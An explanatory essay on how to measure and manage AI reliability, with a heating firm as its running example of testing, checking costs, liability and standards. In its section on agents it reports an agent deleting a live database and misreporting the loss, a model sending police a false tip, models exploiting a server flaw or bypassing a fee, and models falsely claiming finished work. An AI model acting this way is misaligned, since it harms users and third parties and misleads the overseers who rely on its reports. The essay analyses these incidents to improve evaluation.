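LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but a tool could meet that description by linking to a real case and still misdescribe it. A lawyer can confirm that a case exists in a minute, but has to read it to check that it supports the argument. If each answer had an independent 17% chance of such a fault, a lawyer who relied on ten answers would have an 84% chance of relying on at least one faulty answer.

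### When an agent acts on its own mistake

Unlike a wrong answer, which does no harm until somebody uses it, an AI agent can do damage before anyone reads its output. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform for writing software. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. The agent also reportedly produced false test results and made-up data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page.

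Lemkin seems to have believed the agent's statement that the deletion was permanent. But The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also restores the database. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post. The false statement could have harmed Lemkin more than the deletion, because a user who thinks the data are gone for good has no reason to try to restore them.

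Rabanser and colleagues mention this case alongside OpenAI's Operator, an agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. They write that internal assessments had judged all of these systems capable. They do not say what the assessments contained, but an ordinary coding benchmark would have been little help with Replit's agent. SWE-bench gives credit for completed changes, whereas an agent should make no changes during a code freeze. It would also count a wiped practice database as just one failed task.

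Replit responded by separating databases and making rollback safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. Those changes limit the damage the agent can do, even if nobody can predict when it will go wrong.

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "someone matching the description" in the area, although the site described no suspect. The police later found that the tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Without the spam filter, a detective might have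 spent days looking for a witness who did not exist.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several incidents, including the tip. In another, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's server, so it found a flaw in the server's software and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and attributes most of them to persistence, meaning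 that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

The model that sent the false police tip met no obstacle, so persistence does not explain what it did. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. A test that counts broken rules could detect a model that evades a fee, but might give this one a perfect score because no rule covered forms. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its monitoring.

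### The price of checking every answer

Rabanser and colleagues cite a global study by Anthropic in which more than 80,000 people gave their views on AI. Their most common concern was unreliability, which included the burden of checking.

Suppose the heating firm's model drafts 1,000 replies a week and 5% of them are wrong. If the 50 wrong replies look just like the 950 right ones, checking half the replies will find about half the errors. To find them all, someone has to check all 1,000, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes each.

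That is worth doing only if errors are expensive enough. Let q be the chance that a reply is wrong, L the loss if a wrong reply goes out and v the cost of checking it. The firm should check when

qL > v

At £30 an hour, two minutes of checking costs £1. If q, the chance that a reply is wrong, is 5%, the firm should check any reply where an error would cost more than £20. That includes advice about gas, but perhaps not a reminder about opening hours.

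The time saved also depends on how long the model's drafts take to check. If an engineer needs ten minutes to write a reply from scratch and has to rewrite one draft in twenty, then with two minutes of checking per draft, each reply takes two and a half minutes on average. If checking takes nine minutes, because the engineer has to look up every part number, the average is nine and a half minutes and the model saves only half a minute per reply.

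An engineer checking 1,000 replies from a model could use confidence scores to start with the most doubtful ones, but only if the scores are lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 95% of the time could attach "95% sure" to all 1,000 replies and be well calibrated, but the engineer still couldn't tell which replies to check first.

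The table shows how many of the 1,000 replies the engineer must check to catch 45 of the 50 errors, depending on the signal's AUC, the measure Steyvers and colleagues used. These counts hold if the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width.

| AUC (chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one) | Replies to check | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
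| 0.50 (no signal) | 900 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 826 | 28 |
| 0.77 | 609 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 186 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 66 | 2 |

A signal only as good as the judgment of people who read a model's explanations (about 0.6) would save the engineer just two and a half hours. The models' internal probabilities (about 0.77) would save about a third of the work if the product displayed them. The engineer would need a much better signal than either to make checking a small job.

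In every row of the table, five wrong replies still go out each week. The real number would be higher, because the table assumes that the engineer recognises every error, and people often don't.

### Who pays when nobody catches the error

In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay the difference. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where it suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

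The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot was probably an older kind of program, but the tribunal's reasoning would also apply to a foundation model. Other courts do not have to follow the decision, but if a heating firm's model promised a customer a free repair and the firm refused to provide it, the customer would likely cite Moffatt.

Professionals cannot pass the blame to the software. The judge in *Mata* faulted the lawyers for failing as gatekeepers. One American court now requires whoever files a document to verify that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library notes. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. The English judge warned of the dangers of using AI "without verification", according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

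Standard contracts leave the firm little room to recover its losses from the model's supplier. In its terms for individual users, for example, OpenAI has told them to check output before relying on it and has capped its liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, unless local law overrides the cap. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

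Insurance may not cover losses caused by a model's mistakes. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. Because the exclusions are optional, one firm may be covered while another with the same model and the same kind of policy is not.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give some injured people a stronger claim. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this excessively hard to prove, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Manufacturers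 cannot use their terms and conditions to exclude this liability.

The Directive would not have helped most of the people in this section, even if it had applied to them. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data outside purely professional use, but not purely financial loss, and companies cannot claim. That rules out Moffatt's fare, the lawyers' fines and Lemkin's business database. The family with the faulty boiler could have a claim if carbon monoxide made them ill. But according to the Directive's preamble, information is not a product, so a developer might argue that bad advice about a boiler is only information. Courts have not yet decided when a wrong answer makes a program defective.

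### Incidents without a denominator

All these cases show that harm occurs, but they cannot show how often. The length of a list such as Charlotin's depends on roughly four things:

recorded cases = uses × error rate × share noticed × share recorded

Charlotin can count errors but not how often lawyers use models, so the list doesn't give an error rate. If lawyers used models twice as much and the models made half as many errors per use, the list would grow at the same speed. The list also misses any invented case that neither the judge nor the other side looked up.

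Lists also differ in what they include. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in judgments published in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 UK cases by late October, some of them only suspected. The Bureau's 25 include undisclosed use of AI as well as errors. In one, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement. Copilot may well have done what the officer wanted, in which case the fault lay with the request.

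Incident numbers in *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* run to at least 1,697. In Incident 1697, a police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. That is a serious abuse, but it does not show whether the system was reliable.

People can disagree about how often a failure happens even when they know how many times it has happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds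 and found no others as serious. That makes four in 481 million, or one in 120 million.

The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, although the models had not become any safer. Automatic filters selected only 2% of the larger set for closer review, so most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system. The higher rate is more relevant to someone who plans to give an agent internet access, and the rate in tests with the same misconfiguration may be higher still.

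Tests alone don't show how much harm errors cause in use. Magesh and colleagues could calculate an error rate because they knew how many questions they had asked, but nobody filed those answers in court. Estimating the harm to clients would also require knowing what lawyers ask and how many errors they catch before filing.

The lists also leave out successes. If someone who cannot afford a lawyer gets a sound argument from a chatbot, that will not appear in a database of hallucinations. Many of the developers in METR's study were unwilling to give up AI for half their work, which suggests that they valued it despite having to check its output. The developers He and colleagues studied produced more code with AI.

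These gains do not always go to the people who bear the losses. A lawyer may draft an appeal in half the time, but the client may stay in prison because of an invented witness. The Philadelphia police had no part in Anthropic's test and did not benefit from it, but they received a false tip. The heating firm saves seven and a half minutes on an average reply, while the family with the boiler gets a quicker answer at best.

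## Testing that predicts behaviour better

Before any customer depends on its model, the heating firm can estimate how often the model makes mistakes on the firm's own calls, though it cannot predict which replies will be wrong.

### Testing on one's own calls

The firm draws calls at random from a full year's log, so that frozen pipes come up about as often in the test as they do in real calls. Before seeing any of the model's replies, an engineer writes down what each reply must contain to pass. The firm then runs every sampled call through the product it plans to use, and the engineer grades the replies against those notes.

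Passing a test has to depend on the result, not on whether the model marks the job as finished. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

Most firms will adjust their instructions to the model as they go, and the calls they use for that cannot count towards the final result. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, lists counting them among the most common serious mistakes. It suggests exploring by hand on two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the full set and keeping the other 20–30% unseen until the end. At those percentages, a final set of 300 calls would need a pool of 1,000 to 1,500. However, the guidance describes the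 percentages in a footnote as a rule of thumb, and a firm with little to tune can manage with fewer calls.

Suppose the manager can live with 2% of replies being wrong but not with 5%. At 1,000 replies a week, that is the difference between 20 wrong replies and 50. If the model errs with probability p on each of n calls, and the firm accepts it when it makes at most c errors, then

P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to c

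The table gives rules under which a 5% model has less than one chance in twenty of getting through.

| Calls tested | Accept if errors are at most | Chance of accepting a 5% model | Chance of accepting a 2% model | Grading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.7% | 40% | 3 hours |
| 300 | 8 | 3.4% | 85% | 10 hours |
| 500 | 16 | 3.4% | 97% | 17 hours |

With 100 calls, a rule strict enough to stop the bad model also rejects the good one 60% of the time. For most purposes 300 calls would be enough, though a model with a true error rate of 3% would pass slightly less than half the time. Comparing two models takes more calls. If one errs on 2% of calls and the other on 5%, and the firm tests them on separate calls, it needs about 590 calls per model for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

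Running some of the calls several times will show which errors recur, but adding different calls improves the estimate of the error rate more than repeating the same ones.

Errors also differ in what they cost. Say model A errs on 2% of calls, and one in ten of its errors misses a gas danger, while model B errs on 5% but only ever gets opening hours wrong. If a wrong opening time costs £5 and a missed gas danger £10,000, and A's other errors are as cheap as B's, the expected loss per reply is

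A: 0.018 × £5 + 0.002 × £10,000 ≈ £20

B: 0.05 × £5 = £0.25

The firm should prefer the model that errs more often, but the random sample might not show this. If one call in fifty concerns a gas danger and model A gets a tenth of those wrong, the fault affects 0.2% of all calls and has a 55% chance of not appearing in a sample of 300. The firm can make the fault easier to detect by testing a second sample made up entirely of gas calls, where model A would fail on about 20 out of 200. Multiplying that failure rate by one-fiftieth gives the rate of gas-call failures among all calls.

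OpenAI's forecast from replayed conversations is the closest thing to direct evidence for testing on real inputs. It was wrong mainly where the test set-up differed from the live product, which is a good reason to test through the product itself. In the Oxford medical trial, by contrast, scores on exam questions about the same medical conditions were a poor predictor of how patients would fare.

Replaying a log tests a model's first replies well but long conversations badly, because the customers in the log were answering an engineer's questions. If the model asks something different, the log contains no reply. A second language model could play the customer, but the simulated patients in the Oxford trial did much better than real people, and simulated boiler owners may do the same.

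NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), which is still a draft, describes a four-stage method organisations can use to build tests of this kind around their own goals.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

A test on the firm's calls gives one overall error rate, but the manager would also like to know which calls the model is likely to get wrong.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, try to predict from the question alone whether a model will answer it correctly. They wrote 18 rating scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o rated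 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, after its ratings had agreed well with those of five human raters. Fifteen models then answered the questions, and the researchers trained a simple program for each model to estimate its chance of success from the 19 numbers.

The scales also measure models and questions in the same units. A model's ability is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. One 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem has a demand of about 2, and the model gets 90.5% of that benchmark right. On OlymMATH Hard, where some of the demands reach 4 or 5, it gets 13.3%. Both benchmarks are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, but someone who knew only one of these scores would not expect the other.

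The table shows the AUC, which measures how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones, on questions the program had not seen. The last column applies the AUC to the case of the engineer who wants to catch 45 of the 50 errors in 1,000 replies, using the same bell-curve assumption as before.

| Where the new questions came from | AUC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates | Replies to check |
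|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the program had trained on | 0.84 | 1 point | 473 |
| Tasks it had not trained on | 0.81 | 2 points | 535 |
| Benchmarks it had not trained on | 0.75 | 4 points | 642 |

A model's average score gives every question the same chance of success, so its AUC is 0.5 and the engineer would have to check 900 replies. A language model trained to predict success from the question's text did as well as the scales on familiar tasks but fell further behind them as the questions became less familiar. The ratings evidently capture something that also helps predict success on unfamiliar questions.

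They carry over less well for models that reason at length, the kind people now use. In the preprint of the same paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that on new benchmarks the AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. They attribute this to the 20 benchmarks having too few very hard questions and missing some combinations of demands. That is plausible and could be tested with better data. However, the most accurate of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, so the study does not show how well the method works on current models.

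A four-point gap is also too large for a manager who needs to tell 2% from 5%. Every question in the study came from a benchmark and included the necessary facts. A rater would probably mark the message about a boiler that keeps cutting out as easy, because it doesn't mention the headaches.

### Predicting one benchmark from another

*General scales* predicts answers to single questions, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predict benchmark scores from scores on other benchmarks. Their prediction errors look small.

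BenchPress is a program that predicts missing benchmark scores. Its developers collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the possible pairs. Two underlying numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation among models on benchmarks they shared, and BenchPress uses this pattern to fill in the missing scores. When the developers hid known scores, half of the predictions fell within 4.6 points of the actual scores. For pairs of models at least five points apart on a benchmark, the completed tables ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

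Some of the other results make the method look more accurate than it is, because they count each known score as a perfect prediction. Knowing five well-chosen scores reportedly reduces the median error to 3.93 points. For 27 newly released models, the median was 4.83 points with five known scores and 2.57 with ten. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, the list of errors includes ten zeros, so the reported median is the third-smallest of the 15 real errors. GPT-5.5 had a lower error than BenchPress, at 3.50 points, when it was given the scores of five similar models and the real names of everything. Without the names its error was 4.70, so it may have relied partly on memorised published results.

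A laboratory that tests dozens of versions of a model could save a lot of money this way. The heating firm could not use BenchPress to predict results with customers, because it can only predict missing scores on a benchmark that some models have already been tested on, and no model has a score for "replies our engineers would accept". The firm would first have to run its own test on several models. The researchers kept only benchmarks with scores for at least eight models.

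Benchmarks also share faults that customers' calls do not have. If leaked test questions had raised every score in the table by ten points, BenchPress would predict the inflated scores about as accurately as the present ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their program predicts what the public table would show, and that running a benchmark can still reveal where a model fails.

### Setting a limit and handing over the rest

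Once the firm has an error rate it trusts, it must decide what the model may do. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter that draws on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, argues that thresholds should depend on how the model is used. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to help a person who checks its work, but not to act alone.

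*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a document that a bank would keep for each agent. It would state how much the agent does on its own, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and what safeguards contain it. If the agent fails a safety test, the bank cannot issue the document, however good the average results are. The document's claims expire on a set date, or sooner if any of the changes it lists occurs. They can also be shown to be false. For example, if a person is supposed to approve each action but the logs show people approving everything by reflex, the agent is working with more freedom than the bank stated.

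The firm's version would fit on a page. It would allow the current version of the model to draft replies about bookings and bills, forbid it to advise on gas, and require an engineer to approve everything else. It would lapse when the supplier updates the model. The banking proposal is a working draft from September, so it is too early to know whether agents with such documents cause fewer losses.

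The firm can also let the model decline to answer. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. Many benchmarks score this as a failure.

How much this helps depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose 5% of 1,000 replies are wrong and the firm wants an error rate of at most 2% among those it sends automatically. If the confidence scores were as good as the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured (an AUC of 0.77), an engineer would have to take over about 375 replies. With an AUC of 0.95, the number would fall to about 52. If the scores carried no information about which replies were wrong, handing over more of them would not lower the error rate among the rest.

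The firm should therefore consider the model's error rate on the replies it sends together with the share of requests it hands over, since a model that declines everything makes no errors. Agents are the harder case because, according to Princeton University, most cannot distinguish the tasks they will complete from those they will fail.

### Releasing in stages and watching afterwards

No test before release covers everything, so the firm can introduce the model to customers gradually. For the first few weeks, the model drafts replies that are not sent, and an engineer compares them with the replies the firm did send. Next, an engineer approves each draft before it goes to a customer. Later, the model answers booking questions without review, though it may never answer gas questions that way. The first customers at each stage still bear some risk, but a fault affects a few dozen people instead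 of all customers.

Staged release also provides the conversations missing from the log, because real customers now respond to the model's own questions. But it finds rare faults slowly. If the model handles 50 calls a week on its own and makes no serious errors in six weeks, its rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three.

After that, the firm needs to notice if the model gets worse. It can't rely on complaints, because a customer who gets a plausible wrong answer has no reason to complain. An engineer could grade 50 random replies a week, but would typically find only one error at a 2% error rate and two or three at 5%. With counts that small, one bad week doesn't prove that the model has got worse.

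Pan and colleagues recommend sequential methods, which add up the evidence over time. In a simple version, the engineer keeps a tally that rises by 30 for each wrong reply, falls by 1 for each right one and never drops below zero. The 30-to-1 ratio comes from how much more likely an error is at a 5% error rate than at 2%. The tally tends to fall by about 0.4 per reply at 2% and rise by about 0.55 at 5%. If the firm investigates whenever the tally reaches 120, it will usually notice a jump to 5% after about four weeks, with less than one false alarm a year on average. In those four weeks it will have sent about 200 wrong replies, compared with 80 at the 2% rate. Grading more replies each week would shorten the delay in proportion.

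### How far the comparison with aviation goes

Princeton University's letter takes much of this from aviation. An aircraft system must meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target is stricter when a failure would do more harm. Afterwards, crews can report mistakes and near misses anonymously to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the letter credits with enormous gains in safety.

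AI developers could copy aviation's incident reporting. A pilot who reports a near miss helps other crews avoid it, and a firm that reported that its model had invented part numbers could warn other firms using the same model. But aviation also has a count of flights, which makes it possible to calculate how often incidents happen. Lists of AI incidents rarely come with a count of uses, so Pan and colleagues use them only to classify causes.

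Aviation's targets are harder to copy for foundation models. An aircraft keeps its certified configuration or goes through approval again when it changes. Pan and colleagues want the same for AI, with new tests of whatever a changed prompt, tool or model might affect, but customers often don't learn of the change. An aircraft part also has a defined job, whereas a foundation model may get a question about a boiler and then one about a tenancy. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so a second copy of a model is a less effective backup than a second engine.

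Even in aviation, testing alone does not establish that software meets the strictest reliability targets. Butler and Finelli showed that the testing would take far too long. The analogy with aviation is therefore a stronger argument for limiting what a model may do and keeping good records of what it did than for certifying its failure rate.

### What the new standards ask for, and whom they bind

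NIST's January 2026 draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, sets out voluntary and preliminary practices for choosing a benchmark to suit a stated purpose, running it, and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff who test models, including staff at firms that only use them.

A companion document deals with the statistics. Besides the two kinds of accuracy discussed earlier, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* recommends a method called a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

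log(chance of right answer / chance of wrong answer) = θ − b

Fitting a statistical model to all the answers at once uses more of the information than averaging does, so it usually gives narrower margins of error. It also requires extra assumptions, only some of which can be checked against the data. NIST also found that the usual formula overstates the uncertainty when the aim is only to describe performance on a fixed set of questions. These improvements don't help if the test questions differ from the ones customers ask.

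The network's guidance of July 2026 builds on the NIST draft and is stricter about several faults described in earlier sections. It tells evaluators to validate a model judge against human grades on a representative sample, keep full logs, record which provider served the model, and report any sign that the model recognised the test. It also notes that evaluators who automate grading tend to favour whatever a machine can score. But it leaves out agents, studies of how people use a model, and the interpretation of results, which are where a buyer most needs help. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agents will get particular attention next. UK AISI's example of an open question is still how to test a whole product instead of a model.

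Neither document is binding. In the United States, government testing before release also depends on companies' agreement. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* lists voluntary arrangements between CAISI and five companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), and an executive order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary testing framework. American bank regulators could have gone further, but according to Hsu and colleagues, their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk leaves out generative AI.

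The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them. Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, and NAAIMES notes that the Code asks for evidence that test results can be reproduced and that they hold under real conditions. That comes close to requiring tests that predict behaviour in use, but it applies to large-scale dangers such as help with weapons, not to how well a model answers questions about heating.

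A contract can make a voluntary practice mandatory. NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the US government's purchasing agency to support evaluation at the purchasing stage. A small firm has less bargaining power, but it can ask a supplier for notice of updates and for results on a set of calls the supplier has not seen. NIST is trying hidden tests on a larger scale. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that a new programme withholds its test data from models before testing, starting with models that handle images as well as text.

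### Outside evaluators

Outside testers usually see less than the developer does. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide whether outsiders assess its models.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such tests as extra evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. That description does not cover claims about how well a model handles ordinary work.

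An evaluator placed inside an AI company could examine evidence that customers never see, such as internal logs and unpublished tests. That could expose cases where the company reported only the best of many results. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes producing test results from judging whether the evidence supports a company's claims, and argues that the two need different skills. Judging the evidence may matter more for an inside evaluator, because the company will probably still run most of the tests.

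### Cost, gaming and false confidence

At £30 an hour, grading 300 calls costs the firm £300, which is small compared with the damage from 30 extra wrong replies a week. But repeating it after every update, with a separate set for gas calls and several runs of each, could cost thousands of pounds a year. The French AI institute, as summarised by UK AISI, advises asking first which results would change the decision, and starting with a light test. If the model gets 15 of the first 50 calls wrong, the firm can stop testing.

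People can also game the new measures, as they did the old ones. Under the rule for 300 calls, a model with a 5% error rate has a 3.4% chance of passing. If a supplier tries 20 equally poor versions, each on a fresh set of calls, there is an even chance that at least one will pass. NAAIMES favours writing down the experiments before testing starts, which makes repeated attempts harder to hide, but only if someone outside the supplier holds the record. A supplier can also lower the error rate by making the model decline more often, and keep the incident count low by not looking for incidents.

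A careful testing procedure may also convince people of more than it has shown. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* raises this concern about tests for dangerous capabilities, quoting the UK institute's statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". It argues that developers should have to prove safety before they proceed, instead of leaving outsiders to prove danger. That demand is reasonable where one failure could be catastrophic, but no finite test could provide such proof, so in practice it is an argument for not building some systems. For lower-stakes systems such as a booking assistant, an estimate with a known margin of error is still useful.

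The same danger exists on a small scale. If a supplier puts "independently verified, 2% error rate" on its website, a buyer may not ask whose calls the evaluator used, which version of the model answered them or what counted as an error. A firm that gets mostly gas calls could buy the product based on a test that used mostly booking calls.
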